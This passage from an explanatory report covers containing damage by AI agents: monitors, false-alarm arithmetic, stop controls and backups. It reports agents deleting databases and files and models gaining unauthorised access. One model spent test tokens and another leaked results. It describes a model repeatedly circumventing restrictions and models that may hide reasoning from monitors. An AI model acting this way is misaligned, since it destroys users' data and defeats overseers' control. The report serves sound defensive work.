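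Neither OpenClaw nor Cowork appears to use a CaMeL-style design for its general agent. OpenClaw's normal loop gives each tool result to the same model that chooses the next action. Claude Code's auto mode applies a small part of the idea by withholding tool results from its classifier, but the agent that proposes the actions has already read them.

Repetitive work is a better fit. A scheduled task that collects figures from the same three files every Monday and sends them to the same manager always needs the same few steps. A developer could write and check the plan once, give the agent read-only access to those files, and hard-code the manager's address. An injected instruction could still put false figures in the report, but it couldn't delete the files or send the report to someone else.

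## Can monitoring, stop controls and backups limit the damage?

An agent in a sandbox with narrow permissions can still damage whatever its job requires it to change. To limit this damage, an owner can use software to monitor the agent, keep a reliable way to stop it, and store copies of the data where the agent can't reach them.

### Nine seconds and 103 seconds

A monitor is a program, often a second language model, that checks an agent's work for signs of trouble. How much it can prevent depends on when it acts. A log only records actions for someone to read afterwards. An alert notifies a person while the agent keeps working. With a blocking check, the platform holds an action until the monitor approves it.

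The deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds, and the script that destroyed Craig's 48,218 live files ran for 103 seconds.

| Type of monitoring | PocketOS (9 seconds) | Craig's files (103 seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Log read afterwards | Too late, though it could identify the volume | Too late, though it could list the lost files |
| Alert during the session | Almost certainly too late | Could have saved some of the files |
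| Blocking check | In time, if the check recognised the danger | In time, if the check found out where the links led |

The PocketOS agent sent a single request that nobody could cancel once Railway had accepted it, so an alert about the request would have come too late. An alert a few steps earlier, when the agent was searching unrelated files for an access token, might have helped if somebody had seen it and acted before the agent used the token.

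Craig's script deleted about 540 files a second on average. If an alert had gone out at the start and he had stopped the script 30 seconds later, it would already have deleted about 16,000 files.

Another developer, Sebastien Guillemot, stopped a deletion too late to save his work. In August 2026 he asked Claude for a script to clear up the temporary files that agents leave behind. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* reports that the agent ran a test to check that the script would refuse to delete important folders. The test correctly identified his home directory as dangerous to delete. But the test's clean-up command didn't have to pass the same safety check, and it deleted the directory because the agent had used the same variable name for both steps.

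People often have little time to respond. In a February 2026 study, Anthropic found that the median turn in Claude Code, the stretch of work before the agent stops, lasted about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of turns lasted more than 45 minutes, and by then the user may well be doing something else. New users interrupted the agent in about 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%, which Anthropic takes as a sign of active monitoring. But users most often interrupted to correct the agent or supply missing technical information, so these figures don't show how often they caught something dangerous.

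### What a monitor can examine

The simplest monitors examine commands. They can flag a request to delete a volume before it leaves the machine, but may miss a command whose wording doesn't show its effect, such as the `diff` command that emptied 22 live tables.

A monitor can also check how much data the agent is sending out of the system, where, and to whose account. The account matters because the file in PromptArmor's staged theft went to an approved address.

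A monitor that compares the agent's actions with the user's request can reveal problems that no single command shows. Fixing a login error in a test environment doesn't normally involve searching unrelated files for a token, let alone deleting a disk. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that each step can look acceptable while the whole sequence leads to a result the user would never approve. The monitor needs its own copy of the user's original limits, because compaction can remove them from the agent's context window.

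The model's written reasoning may give the earliest warning. In OpenAI's wallet case, the reasoning included the question of whether the model could ethically spend a stranger's test tokens. A monitor could have paused the session then, before the model spent them. But if developers penalise a model during training for writing about misconduct, it may learn to leave out the reasoning and behave the same way. Anthropic therefore tries to avoid training on this reasoning, but *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that mistakes in the company's training software caused it to do so in a fraction of runs.

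### How Anthropic and OpenAI monitor their own agents

Logs are useful only if a person or program examines them. Until the summer of 2026, Anthropic watched some high-risk evaluations live but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of the transcripts afterwards. Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents during testing. Anthropic began the investigation that led to their disclosure only after OpenAI had reported an incident of its own. OpenAI took three months to discover that its model had spent the test tokens.

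Anthropic has since added a classifier to its testing environments that looks for escape attempts and unexpected internet access. If it detects either, it blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic built a similar classifier for its higher-risk training environments and modified it so that training wouldn't reward models for evading it. For most other internal use of its newest agents, the company relies on reviewing records afterwards.

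When outside organisations test Anthropic's models without the usual cyber safeguards, Anthropic also asks them to monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic throughout each run. They should give their monitor a description of what the exercise permits and end the run if the model goes beyond it.

Anthropic's announcement describes coverage only as "most" and gives no detection or false alarm rates. In an April 2026 risk report, Anthropic had already said it hoped to improve the coverage of its internal monitoring. In September, it acknowledged that improving monitoring becomes harder as models advance.

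OpenAI built its monitor after suspending internal use of a model designed to work for very long periods. Earlier models had usually stopped when they hit a restriction, but this one often kept trying to get around it. The monitor reviews the whole session and can pause it and alert the user, who can let the model continue if the alarm was false.

OpenAI tested the monitor and its other new safeguards by replaying a small set of sessions in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught "considerably more" misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI rated all the actions they missed as low severity. It doesn't say how many sessions it replayed, or how many actions the safeguards caught or missed. In one missed case, the model ran a command to kill every process it had permission to kill on the machine. The command failed only because it timed out, so the low severity rating seems to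 depend partly on luck.

OpenAI restored access to the model for a limited group and reported no serious circumvention in the following weeks. This is encouraging, but the company can count only the circumvention it detects. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reports that the company extended its monitoring again in August, during a two-week pause in training its latest models. The most useful published measurement is still Apollo Research's test of the auto mode classifier, in which the classifier missed between 7% and 12% of harmful actions.

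### Ninety-nine real alerts among 10,000 false ones

Even a much better monitor would produce mostly false alarms if harmful actions are rare. Suppose that agents take a million actions and that one in 10,000 is harmful. If the monitor detects 99% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones, it will catch 99 harmful actions and raise 9,999 false alarms.

There are 100 harmful actions, and the monitor flags 99 of them. It also flags 1% of the other 999,900, which makes 9,999 false alarms. Only about one alert in 102 is real. In general, if *r* is the share of actions that are harmful, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false alarm rate, the share of alerts that are real is

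*rd* / (*rd* + (1 − *r*)*f*).

Raising *d* from 99% to 100% would add one real alert and leave all 9,999 false ones.

The owner can improve the result by checking fewer harmless actions. In Anthropic's sample of real tool calls, 0.8% appeared irreversible, which would be 8,000 in a million. The table assumes that these 8,000 include all 100 harmful actions and that the monitor is as accurate on them as on the full million.

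| | All actions | Irreversible actions only |
|---|---|---|
| Actions checked | 1,000,000 | 8,000 |
| Real alerts | 99 | 99 |
| False alerts | 9,999 | 79 |
| Share of alerts that are real | 1% | 56% |
| Time to review them at one minute each | 168 hours | 3 hours |

If half of the alerts are real, people have a good reason to keep reading them. But the platform has to identify correctly which actions are irreversible. If it wrongly treats 30 of the 100 harmful actions as reversible, the monitor never checks those 30 and detects only about 69 of the 100, even though it catches nearly all of the actions it checks.

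The effect of a false alarm also depends on what the monitor does. It takes up a reviewer's time if the monitor reads logs, but interrupts somebody's work if the monitor blocks actions. An agent that makes 200 tool calls in a session would be wrongly blocked twice on average if the monitor checked every call, but only about once every 60 sessions if it checked only the irreversible ones. An owner could therefore block only irreversible actions and review the rest in a log.

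False alarms can also lead reviewers to dismiss real problems. Anthropic found that its staff had sometimes wrongly dismissed warnings about flawed training environments as false positives, so the environments stayed in use longer than they should have. Those warnings were about training tasks rather than agents' actions, but people reviewing agents' actions could easily make the same mistake.

### Why a stop message can arrive too late

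Yue was watching her agent trash her mail, so she didn't need an alert, but her orders to stop didn't work. The platform may process an order typed in chat as just another message for the model.

OpenClaw's *Command queue* says that, by default, the platform delivers such a message to the model after the current tool calls have finished and before the model runs again. OpenClaw's *Steering queue* confirms that the message doesn't interrupt a tool that is already running. Suppose the agent has started a script that trashes 1,000 emails at one per second. If the owner writes "that's my real inbox" after ten seconds, the model receives the message more than 16 minutes later, when the script has finished.

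If the platform can't add a message to the current run, it holds the message until the run ends. Earlier versions of OpenClaw held ordinary messages this way by default. Even when the message arrives promptly, the model may misread it or carry on anyway.

An independent stop control has to bypass the queue and the model. The platform itself must recognise the stop command, end the run and cancel any queued work. OpenClaw cancels the queued messages first, because otherwise the next one could start a new run as soon as the current one ended. The control also has to end any programs the agent has started, and the owner must be able to use it from a phone.

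OpenClaw already recognised some stop phrases in this way in February 2026. Within days of Yue's post, it released a test version, 2026.2.24, that recognised more. The additions include "stop openclaw", "please stop", equivalents in several other languages, and "do not do that", the exact words Yue had sent at 6:01 (OpenClaw, 2026). The program also began to accept punctuation at the end of a stop phrase, so "STOP OPENCLAW!!!" now works. The release notes don't mention Yue, but her case probably prompted the change.

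OpenClaw recognizes a stop phrase only when it is the whole message. "Stop deleting my mail" isn't among the phrases listed in its *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run*, so the platform would presumably pass it to the model like any other message. Someone may not remember this while the agent is deleting their mail. Owners can also send `/stop`, or switch to a mode in which any new message ends the current run.

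Background processes are a remaining weakness. OpenClaw advises the owner to ask the agent to kill them, so stopping them depends on the model again. In Hermes Agent, the `/stop` command kills all background processes, according to Nous Research's *Slash Commands Reference*. Replit holds queued messages until its agent's turn ends but provides a separate Stop button that interrupts the work.

Local controls cannot cancel a request that another company's server has already carried out. An owner who suspects that an agent is misusing an account should also revoke the agent's access token from another device. This prevents new requests with that token, even from a copy of the agent running elsewhere or a thief who has the token.

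### Getting the data back

A trash folder helps only if the agent uses it. Shortly after Cowork launched, the investor Nick Davidov asked it to organise his wife's desktop and allowed it to delete only temporary Office files. Docker, which sells software for isolating programs, reports that the agent deleted 15 years of family photos with commands that bypassed the Mac's Trash. He recovered them because Apple's iCloud service keeps deleted files for 30 days.

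Davidov's photos survived because the storage service delayed the deletion, regardless of which command the agent used. Without such a delay, the owner may have to try recovery software. In *Cursor Agent Completely Wiped My C*, a thread on Cursor's forum, a reply advises a user who had lost his files to stop writing anything to the drive, because new data can overwrite the old. It also warns that recovery rarely works on solid-state drives, the kind in most current laptops. The computer signals to such a drive which areas are no longer in use, and the drive then clears them.

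Version history keeps earlier copies of each file, so it also helps when an agent overwrites a document instead of deleting it. Baude recovered his notes using Dropbox's version history. Synchronisation alone wouldn't have been enough, because it copies a deletion to every connected device.

A snapshot records the state of a whole disk or database at one moment. It is useful after a large deletion, when nobody knows which files are missing, but restoring it also removes any wanted changes made since. Snapshots are often stored in the same account as the live data, where a single access token with broad permissions can delete both.

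The safest copy is a backup that the agent's credentials can't change. A separate service can read the live data and store copies under its own account, with no login for that account on the agent's machine. If the agent's machine has to upload the copies, its credentials should let it add new copies but not alter or delete old ones. Craig's local Git history wasn't a backup of this kind, because his agent could delete it along with the project.

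Backups also need to be recent, and someone should try restoring one before an emergency. A daily backup limits the loss to about a day's work, whereas the newest copy Crane could restore himself was three months old. Guillemot had no daily backup, but Tom's Hardware reports that he rebuilt most of his data from sources including Git and his session logs. An agent's logs can contain the text of files it read or wrote, so they can sometimes serve as a partial backup.

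#### What Railway changed

Before PocketOS lost its database, Railway's staff knew that the 48-hour recovery period didn't cover deletions through the API. Another customer had lost a volume that way on April 13, 2026, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion. In *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on Railway's forum, an employee told the customer that the deletion was permanent for this reason.

Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026), dated May 1, announced that deletions through the API would also wait 48 hours. Abdelwahab explains that Railway calculates a deletion time, marks the volume as scheduled for deletion and waits. Railway now also delays deleting the volume's backups, which addresses the problem that made PocketOS's backups seem to vanish.

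Railway also emails the customer a link to restore the volume, so a person hears about the deletion even if an agent requested it alone. In an August forum thread, *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, a customer named meirelon kept repeating a deletion because the volume was still visible. Railway explained that the deletion had worked and the volume was in its waiting period. An agent could make the same mistake and look for a more forceful way to delete the volume.

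Abdelwahab's claim that the PocketOS problem "can't happen moving forward" is reasonable for the immediate loss of a volume through this interface, but the delay helps only if somebody notices the deletion within 48 hours. PocketOS lost its database on a Friday, so the 48 hours would have ended on Sunday. Customers were missing their bookings by Saturday, which would have left time to restore the database. A firm that used its database less often might not have noticed until Monday, when it would have been too late.

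The delay also doesn't cover deletions inside a database. If an agent empties every table, the volume still exists, so Railway has no volume deletion to postpone. The customer would need a snapshot or backup from before the agent emptied the tables.

Railway also recommends that agents connect through its MCP server. The user logs in through a browser and chooses which projects the agent can reach, and the server issues short-lived tokens without storing any on the user's disk. The server offers a fixed set of tools, but an agent can still use a permitted tool on the wrong project, or use the API directly if it finds an old account token. Abdelwahab's claim that the fixed set of tools makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue is therefore too strong. Railway has promised to review how it presents the choice of token.

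### What no backup can repair

Restoring a file doesn't retrieve copies that have already left the system. OpenAI's long-running model had instructions to share one experiment's results only on the company's Slack, but it also published them on GitHub, following a public competition's instructions. OpenAI closed the submission quickly, but several competitors had already seen the method and used it in their own entries. Claude Opus 4.7, which another company was testing on the same competition, also adopted the method and credited OpenAI's submission.

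The leak did little obvious harm, but a company can't recall leaked customer records or medical files either. If an agent leaks a password or access token, the owner can replace it to prevent further use, but a person whose Social Security number is leaked usually remains at risk.

An email can't be unsent once the recipient's server has it, although a quick correction may limit the harm. Some mail services hold outgoing messages for a few seconds so the sender can cancel them, and a platform could hold an agent's messages for longer. A bank may be able to reverse a card payment, but a cryptocurrency transfer is normally final unless the recipient agrees to return the money. PocketOS's customers had already spent days rebuilding their bookings when Railway recovered the data.

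Restoring a backup after a prompt injection can also restore the attacker's instruction. If the agent saved that instruction in a memory file, every later backup of the file contains it. The owner needs a copy from before the agent read the malicious text, and has to use the log to work out when that was.
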